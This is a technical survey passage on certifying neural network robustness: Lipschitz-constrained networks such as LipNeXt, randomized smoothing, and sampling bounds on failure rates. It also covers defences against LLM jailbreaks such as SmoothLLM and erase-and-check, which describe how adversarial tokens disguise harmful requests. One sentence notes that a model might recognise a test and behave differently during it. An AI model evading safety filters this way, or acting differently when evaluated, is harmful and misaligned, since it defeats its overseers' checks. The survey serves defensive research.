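Feed-forward networks without attention normally have a finite Lipschitz constant L, but ordinary training leaves it large and unknown. Brau and colleagues plotted the lead around one CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary residual network, it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies that L is at least 100. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

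A small Lipschitz constant L is useless if the top class's score is barely ahead of the others. When L = 1, certifying an image at radius 1 requires a lead of 1.41, so training has to encourage leads of that size. The loss that Hu and colleagues use does this by raising the scores of rival classes during training.

### Products of layer constants

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid but usually very loose bound for the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A 32-layer network made of sixteen such pairs has a bound of 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, and a true constant of 1.

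The product is exact when every layer is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The two-input matrix whose interval bounds grew to 65,536 after 32 layers is orthogonal, so a network that repeats it has a Lipschitz bound of 1 at any depth.

Activations can reintroduce a gap between a network's Lipschitz bound and its actual response to input changes. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but outputs zero for all negative inputs, so it erases any change among them. The network's certificates are then smaller than they could be.

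### How LipNeXt keeps its layers orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Some earlier methods added a penalty, which keeps the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Others computed each matrix from unconstrained parameters on every training pass, which takes a lot of extra computation.

Hu and colleagues keep the matrix orthogonal at each update by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. Since exp(A)ᵀ exp(A) = exp(−A) exp(A) = I, exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is the product.

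Computing exp(A) exactly takes a lot of computation, but large models train with small learning rates, so A is usually small. When its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 instead. Each such step stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million. These errors add up over thousands of steps, so once per epoch the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

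An image classifier also has to combine neighbouring positions, usually with convolutions. Very few single-channel convolutions preserve length. On a signal that wraps around at its ends, a filter with two weights, a and b, multiplies a constant signal by a + b and an alternating signal by a − b. To preserve length, both factors must be 1 or −1, so (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab = 0, and one weight must be zero. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that the only length-preserving two-dimensional filters, whatever their size, are those that shift the image, possibly flipping its sign.

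LipNeXt uses plain shifts. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, moves a sixteenth of them one position in each of four directions, and multiplies by Rᵀ, so that different blocks shift different mixtures of channels. Without the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of the first 75% of channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 because | |a| − |b| | never exceeds |a − b|. Unlike a ReLU, it preserves the length of a small change to its input unless a value crosses zero.

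### Accuracy on ImageNet

The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz designs. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius. Dashes mark results missing from their comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Generated training images | Standard / certified, radius 36/255 | Standard / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
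| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, size contributed less than the headline result suggests. BRONet with generated images has higher certified accuracy than the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and is only 0.5 points behind the larger LipNeXt, which has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads by 8.2 points, but the only other model compared has 51 million parameters.

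Both radii are small when the change covers the whole image. Suppose an image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, as for VGGNet16. A change of ℓ2 length 1 spread evenly over them moves each by 1/388, about two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255. A change of length 36/255 moves each by less than a tenth of a step, although a change of the same length could move a single value by 36 steps. An ℓ2 certificate at radius 1 therefore doesn't cover an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

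Accuracy on unchanged images also suffers. The two-billion-parameter model reaches 57.0%, compared with 78.80% for the RobustBench leader described earlier, which has no certificates.

### Nine more doublings

Going from two billion parameters to a trillion takes nine doublings. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of network size using a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, at radius 1. They widened a 32-layer network in one series and deepened a network of width 2,048 in the other.

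| Parameters | Certified accuracy, wider networks | Certified accuracy, deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

Widening added between 1.6 and 2.0 points per doubling, with no sign of slowing. Deepening added 2.3, 1.5 and 0.7 points, then lost 0.1.

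The last entry for deeper networks is doubtful because the paper reports two certified accuracies for the same configuration, 128 layers of width 2,048. The entry is 26.8%, but a separate comparison of five billion-parameter network shapes gives 28.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from any doubling of width. If the higher figure is right, the depth curve does not flatten. The paper's other conclusion, that 32 layers is the best depth at this size, rests on differences of at most 1.4 points.

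The only doubling that can be measured on all 1,000 classes, from one billion to two billion parameters, added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. The next table extrapolates the radius 1 result, 22.4%, to a trillion parameters under three assumptions.

| Assumed gain per doubling | Certified accuracy after nine doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.6 to 2.0 points, as on 400 classes | 36.8% to 40.4% |
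| 1.3 points, as on full ImageNet | 34.1% |
| Each gain half the previous one, starting from 1.3 | 23.7% |

The third assumption roughly follows the depth series. A forecaster with only the one doubling on full ImageNet could not choose between the second and third rows, which differ by more than ten points.

Another reason to doubt the projection is that it increases the model 512-fold while the training set stays at about 1.3 million images. On CIFAR-10, which is much smaller, growing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting. With generated images, doubling the model again to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius. However, more data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a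 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% certified accuracy.

In adversarial training, the last gains in accuracy under attack can require far more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 with more than 10²¹ training operations. Their fitted scaling law flattens near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

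Computation would also grow faster than in the first measurements. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter model and 17.8 minutes for the larger one, on the equivalent of eight H100 GPUs, so time doubled with size. But keeping the matrices orthogonal requires multiplying them together, and that work grows with the cube of the width. If the parameter count doubled nine times through width alone, running the network would take about 500 times as much computation, and keeping the matrices orthogonal would take about 11,600 times as much.

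The certificate becomes more sensitive to rounding with depth. Hu and colleagues train in BFloat16, and Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. LipNeXt applies three orthogonal matrices in each of its 32 blocks. If rounding let each one stretch vectors by 0.1%, the true constant could reach 1.001⁹⁶ ≈ 1.10, and certificates that assume a constant of 1 would overstate the radius by about 10%. The actual deviation in LipNeXt may be much smaller.

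### Why attention has no global constant

LipNeXt omits attention, which language models depend on. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in any of the usual norms.

A small example shows the cause. Let three tokens be the single numbers 0, c and −c, let the score between two tokens be their product, and let each token's value be the token itself. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If it moves from 0 to a small δ, its score with c rises and its score with −c falls, and its output becomes approximately

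δ · (1 + 2c²)/3.

The magnification is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Because c can be any size, no constant bounds the magnification for every input.

A Lipschitz constant does exist if the inputs stay within a fixed region. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds on this constant grow with the sequence length and the size of the inputs. Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to attention small, but it has the problem with near-zero standard deviations described earlier.

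One of several replacements for dot-product attention scores tokens by the distance between query and key. *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that this version has a finite Lipschitz constant only if queries and keys share the same weights, which hurts performance. LipsFormer instead uses the cosine of the angle between query and key. It also scales down residual connections, in which each block adds its output to its input. An ordinary residual connection around a block with Lipschitz constant 1 can double a change in the input, so S of them give a bound of 2ˢ. Dividing each block's output by S lowers this bound to (1 + 1/S)ˢ, which is less than e, about 2.72.

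For transformers already in use, *BlockCert* (2025) assumes a constant of 1 per block because its developers could not prove it. They certified local constants only for selected feed-forward parts of TinyLlama, a small language model.

### Transformers trained with a Lipschitz limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models while capping how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They removed layer normalisation, scaled the residual connections and divided attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d. These changes let them calculate a finite Lipschitz constant for the whole model.

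At small scale, the constraint did not visibly hurt performance. A transformer trained on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may have been poorly tuned. The largest models had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text.

| Cap on each matrix | Bound on the constant | Accuracy | Training tokens |
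|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary baseline) | No finite bound | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify a useful radius. With a lead of 10, the radius would be below 10⁻²⁶², while the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

Most of that exponent comes from how the bound treats attention. If every matrix is at its cap of 16, the guaranteed limit on activations in the paper's formulas grows about 47-fold per layer. Attention's constant depends on the square of that limit, so it grows about 2,200-fold per layer, and the product of these factors alone over twelve layers is about 10²²⁰. The guaranteed limit on activations reaches about 10²⁰, while the largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues observed over 393,000 tokens was 160. The true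 constant may therefore be far smaller, and a tighter bound on activations could greatly lower the figure. With the same caps and 100 layers, the current formulas give more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰.

Even the model with a bound of 10 would give weak certificates. The bound defines a vector's size as the root mean square of its entries, and a vocabulary like GPT-2's has 50,257 scores. If the token vectors change by size δ, the top score's lead could shrink by up to √(2 × 50,257) × 10 × δ, or about 3,200δ. A lead of 5 would be guaranteed to survive only changes up to δ ≈ 0.0016, whereas the token vectors can have size 1. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their language models.

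### Whether the constraint costs too much

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue that global Lipschitz limits are the wrong tool for language models. They write that such limits measure distance between token vectors, while the properties of interest concern text. They also say that the limits compound across layers and keep attention from focusing sharply, so developers lose capability and get only very small certified radii. They support these claims with citations, including the study by Newhouse and colleagues, and run no experiments of their own.

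If queries and keys have unit size and scores are divided by d, every score lies between −1 and 1. Among 1,000 tokens, the best match receives at most e/(e + 999/e), or 0.7%, of the attention weight. A head that needs to copy one particular word can't do so with a weight that small. Larger scores would let the head focus more sharply, but they would also raise the Lipschitz constant.

The objection about token vectors is less decisive. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that defines the Lipschitz constant in terms of edits to the text, so one run certifies robustness to up to some number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. The method needs layers whose constants can be bounded under edit distance, so attention remains a problem.

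The accuracy loss is well documented for one design at one size, and its cause is uncertain. Newhouse and colleagues chose their scaling factors by trial and found no principled way to set them. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a newer attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, built from a different mathematical starting point. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt's growth from 64 million to two billion parameters therefore can't be used to estimate how fast certified language models will grow.

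## Statistical guarantees for models too large to bound

Statistical methods need little more than the model's answers, whereas bound propagation works from a network's weights and LipNeXt's certificate comes from its design. A tester queries the model many times and derives a guarantee from how often each answer appears. The compute required is the number of queries times the compute per query, so it doesn't depend on how many neurons are unstable or how errors grow with depth. However, most of these guarantees have a stated chance of being wrong, and some cover only inputs drawn from a particular distribution.

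### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote of a classifier's answers under random noise. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and returns the label that the original classifier assigns most often. The certificate does not cover the original classifier's single answer.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote stays the same for every change of ℓ2 length less than

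R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst classifier consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the input by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The winning label loses most if it occupies the points that become least likely after the move, and those lie on the side facing away from δ. So the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the winning label behind it. To contain a share p of the original cloud, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ away, and the winning label's share becomes

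Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The formula contains no weights or layers, so it holds for any classifier, including a transformer whose attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues note that even then, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

### The sampling ceiling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. If all n samples agree, the limit is easy to derive. The chance of n agreeing samples is pⁿ, and the 99.9% lower limit is the p at which this chance falls to 0.001. For n = 100,000,

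p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so R ≈ 3.8σ.

No classifier can do better with that many samples, not even one that always gives the same answer.

| Agreeing samples | Lower limit on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |
| 1 million | 0.999993 | 4.3σ |
| 1 billion | 0.999999993 | 5.7σ |

Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the inputs harder to classify.

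Running a hundred thousand noisy copies of the prompt through the 7-billion-parameter transformer in the runtime estimate would take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 23 minutes on one of the accelerators assumed there. Bounding every neuron would take about 5,000 times as long. For the dense trillion-parameter model, it would take about 650,000 times as long as sampling, because the number of samples stays the same while the number of neurons grows.

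Sampling still takes much more computation than ordinary use of the model. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. A deployed system also has to vote over noisy copies of each input, because the guarantee applies to the result of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the model, which requires access to the model's internals.

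### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, when no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images. Their method required training the network to classify noisy images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues removed this requirement by putting a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy of the image in one step. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any classifier, including the two networks combined.

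The cleaned images differ slightly from real ones, which lowers accuracy. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that produced the most misleading cleaned images and trained the classifier on those images. Their diffusion model has 552 million parameters and their classifier 87 million. The table gives their certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, alongside the figures they report for the 2022 method.

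| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022, pretrained classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, classifier fine-tuned on cleaned images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

At radius 1.0, LipNeXt's certificate, the best deterministic one described earlier, covers 22.4%. But Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine points, and the small gains over the 2022 method could be due to chance.

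The ceiling can be used to check such tables. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2.0, but 100,000 samples can certify at most 1.9 at that level, so the entry is probably a misprint for σ = 1. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 samples per image and σ of at most 1. At σ = 1, they could certify radius 3.0 only if no more than three of the 10,000 noisy copies got a different label.

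### The dimension limit for ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius R is the largest possible when the tester knows only the vote shares, so the set of changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify from them is exactly an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ box of radius ε in d dimensions has corners at distance ε√d, so certifying the box requires R ≥ ε√d.

For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388. Certifying a radius of 8/255, common in the CIFAR-10 work described earlier, would require R = 12.2. Even if 100,000 samples all agreed, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

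Higher resolution does not necessarily make this worse. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels quadruples √d, but averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels also cuts the noise by a factor of four. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. This depends on neighbouring pixels carrying much the same information. Additional words in a prompt usually carry new information, so language models probably gain less from longer inputs. For the same transformer's 1,000-token prompt, √d is about 2,000, so R = 1 covers changing every number by only 0.0005.

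### Random changes to text

Attacks on language models change words, so several methods replace Gaussian noise with random changes to the text. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random and certifies robustness to a limited number of edits. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies random subsets of k tokens and takes a vote over the results.

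The argument for subsets is simple. If an attacker replaces r of the prompt's n tokens, a random subset misses all of them with probability

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. On those subsets the classifier sees the same text as before, so the winning label's share can fall by at most 1 − q. With 100 tokens, subsets of 10 and a nearly unanimous vote, q is 0.52 for six replaced tokens and 0.47 for seven, so the certificate covers six. With subsets of 50, q is only 0.5 for a single replaced token, and the vote certifies nothing. A useful radius therefore requires a classifier that can recognise a harmful request from a small fraction of its words.

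SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by randomly altering characters in several copies of a prompt and taking a vote over the model's responses. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters change. If each altered copy resists the attack with probability 0.8, a vote over ten copies resists it 99.4% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption to allow rare exceptions and fits a curve to measured attack success rates. The resulting guarantee holds only for attacks that follow the curve, and an attacker can try to write a prompt that still works after its characters change.

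### Erasing tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, get a certificate without voting. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens erased, and flags the prompt as harmful if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding up to d tokens, one of the erased versions is the original request, so erase-and-check flags the disguised prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

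This holds for any filter and any added text, but the number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a 100-token prompt and d = 20.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues measured this growth with a filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model. For scattered tokens, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds at d = 2 to 4.59 seconds at d = 4 and 28.11 seconds at d = 6. Checking a random 30% of the versions caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in the simplest case, but it gives no certificate because the sample can miss the one version needed to detect the attack.

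The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on undisguised harmful requests. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT. When the attacker could add tokens only at the end, the method passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. With Llama 2, accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when the added block could be anywhere, because this requires more checks and each one can raise a false alarm. The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or adds more than d tokens.

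### Limits on a failure rate

The 100% figure comes from only 120 requests, so the true detection rate could be lower. Suppose a system fails with probability q on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3,

q ≤ 3/n, approximately.

If a model handles 120 independent test requests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 2.5%, or about 3/n for n requests. One observed failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and requiring 99.9% confidence with no failures raises it to 6.9/n.

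To show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure. At Mistral's price for input tokens, three billion prompts of 1,000 tokens would cost about $2.1 million, plus the cost of the output, which a large developer can afford. Judging the answers is harder, because people cannot read three billion responses and an automatic judge makes mistakes. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a detected failure doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it raises one false alarm per million responses, someone has to review 3,000 false alarms.

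### Bounds from the tree of possible outputs

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so its possible responses form a tree. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search this tree for harmful responses to a fixed prompt and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful response. Unlike an estimate from sampling, it has no chance of error. The search follows a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless text, and the bound is weaker but still valid if that direction is poor.

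The method was tested on models including Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion), and each experiment took about an hour on one GPU. The prompts asked for dangerous information, and in most experiments a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. For one request to the Llama model, the best lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the 95% upper limit from sampling was 4.9%. For a request to Phi-4, the best lower bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper limits were around 26%, about what the formula gives for 12 responses without a failure.

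The exact bound can prove only that a model is capable of harm. A claim of safety would have to rely on the upper limit, which still comes from sampling and is nearly five orders of magnitude higher for the Llama model.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that explicitly builds part of the tree of possible outputs. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a cap, and groups all other tokens into a single end state. A model checker, a program that analyses every path through a system of states, then computes the exact probability that a property holds in this reduced tree.

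One test measured the chance that a five-token continuation of "The player won because" leaned towards male terms. The threshold was 0.8 and the cap was 15 tokens.

| Model | States | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 0.0224 |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.0003 |
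| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 0.0365 |

Four of these models have about 7 billion parameters, yet their state counts differ by a factor of up to 2,700. The state count depends mainly on how widely a model spreads its probability over next tokens. Gemma-7B's tree was tiny, and Gross and colleagues say the model gave no useful output for this prompt. Continuation length matters even more, because keeping 15 tokens at every step gives up to 759,375 five-token continuations and 15 times as many for each further token.

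The result is exact only for the reduced tree. A threshold of 0.8 over five steps can leave as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability in the tree, and less where the cap applies. The true figure for Mistral-7B is therefore at least 3.65% but could be many times higher. A result of zero does not rule out the behaviour.

### How these guarantees differ from proofs

A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs. Testing a model on three billion prompts sampled from last month's users bounds its failure rate for those users' prompts. That bound no longer applies if the developer updates the weights or opens the model to a new group of users. It is also invalid if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it.

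An attacker can also choose inputs that the distribution almost never produces. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token endings for a harmful request. Even if 10²⁴ of them worked as jailbreaks, a tester who tried three billion at random would almost certainly find none and could correctly report a failure rate below one in a billion. But Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that used automatically generated endings of this length and succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5. Smoothing and erase-and-check avoid this problem because they cover every change of a stated size, but an attacker can still make a larger change.

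Errors in the certificates also add up. At 99.9% confidence, certifying 50,000 images can produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that higher confidence takes many more samples. But when votes are unanimous, lowering the error probability of each certificate to 10⁻⁸ takes only 2.7 times as many samples as 99.9% confidence for the same limit on p. That error probability keeps the chance of even one false certificate among a million below 1%.

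Very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing. If a developer expects N future uses and wants the chance of any failure to stay below 1%, the failure rate must be below 0.01/N. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300N trials without a failure, or 300 for every expected use. A proof that covers every permitted input holds however many times people use the model.

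## Proofs about small domains, components and filters

Proofs can become feasible again if they cover less. A developer can restrict the property to inputs that a computer can list, to one part of the model, or to a small network that filters the large model's inputs. Each restriction reduces what the proof establishes about the large model.

### Listing every input

If k tokens of a prompt may change and each can be any of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ᵏ possible prompts. Running the model on all of them determines exactly whether the property holds, without any bounds. The table gives the time this would take for the 7-billion-parameter transformer and its 1,000-token prompt, on one accelerator that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the free tokens come last, causal masking lets the tester process the fixed part of the prompt once, so each case needs arithmetic for only one new token.

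| Free tokens | Prompts | Free tokens come first | Free tokens come last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 12 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 13 months | 10 hours |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 55,000 years | 55 years |

With two free tokens at the start, enumeration takes 3.5 × 10²² operations, five times as many as bounding every hidden neuron for one prompt. For the dense trillion-parameter model and its longer prompt, enumeration takes 5 × 10²⁵, about 26 times fewer than bounding, because the larger model has far more neurons to bound but not more prompts to try. Enumeration covers whole replaced tokens, whereas the bounds cover small shifts in the numbers that encode the prompt. Enumeration also includes the deployed system's rounding errors if the tester uses the same hardware, software and batch sizes.

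A third free token at the start makes enumeration infeasible. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, no method that only queries the model can avoid testing every prompt, because the model could misbehave on any prompt the tester skips. Covering many prompts at once therefore requires using the weights or some known structure in the set of prompts.

Splitting a continuous input region into small boxes leads to the same exponential growth. With ten pieces per coordinate, an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, needs 100,000 boxes, and a network with 30 inputs needs 10³⁰.

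### Compact proofs

One way to use the weights is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turned the resulting explanations into proofs about every possible input. Its models were transformers with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 17 million, input sequences.

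Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program computes a number from the model's weights, and the theorem guarantees that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the result but can't make it false. The researchers measured a proof's length as the number of operations its program needs.

They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to. They also proved that such a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This leaves about 64³ combinations to check, so they call the proof "cubic". Shorter "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every combination by replacing parts of the calculation with approximations that take less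 computation and assuming the worst-case error.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is four million times shorter than enumeration, and its bound is less than five points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 more points.

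Minimising parts of a sum separately often gives a loose bound, which the averaging step in the last row can tighten. Suppose a verifier needs the minimum of f + g, where f = −y, g = y + z, y is either 0 or 10, and z is either 0 or 1. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because f is smallest at y = 10 and g is smallest at y = 0. The true minimum is 0, because f + g = z. If the verifier first moves the average of g over z, which is y + 0.5, into f, the first part becomes 0.5 for every y. The remainder, z − 0.5, is at least −0.5, so the bound is exactly 0. This step doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

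For a model this shallow, vocabulary size is a minor obstacle. If the cubic formula held for 50,000 tokens, the proof would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 16 seconds on the accelerator assumed above. Composition is a bigger obstacle. The matrix that determines attention in these models is a product of four smaller ones, and the researchers could closely approximate the product with a very simple matrix. But when they approximated the factors separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. Interval bounds loosen with depth for the same reason. The researchers suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up across layers.

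Later proofs have saved less computation or given weaker bounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. The paper's program builds an idealised network from an explanation of how the real one works, computes the idealised network's margin on each input pair, and bounds how far the real network can deviate from it. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks, but it ran only three times as fast as brute force, which has just 120² = 14,400 pairs to try. Earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful bound, so the proof also served as a test of the explanation.

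*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a related criticism of earlier work on networks that add numbers modulo a fixed value. That work described the feed-forward layer by listing its output for every input, which is infeasible for larger inputs and provides no compression.

Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sketches how to automate the step with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The proof tracks how far the real activations can be from the crosscoder's description:

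error after layer l ≤ Kₗ · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The constants multiply with depth, and the new errors are large because several features usually act on each neuron. On TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

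A training penalty can reduce the interaction between features. It raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by 20%. The reconstruction also gets worse with depth. Substituting it into the model preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but 13% of the last layer's.

### Verified circuits

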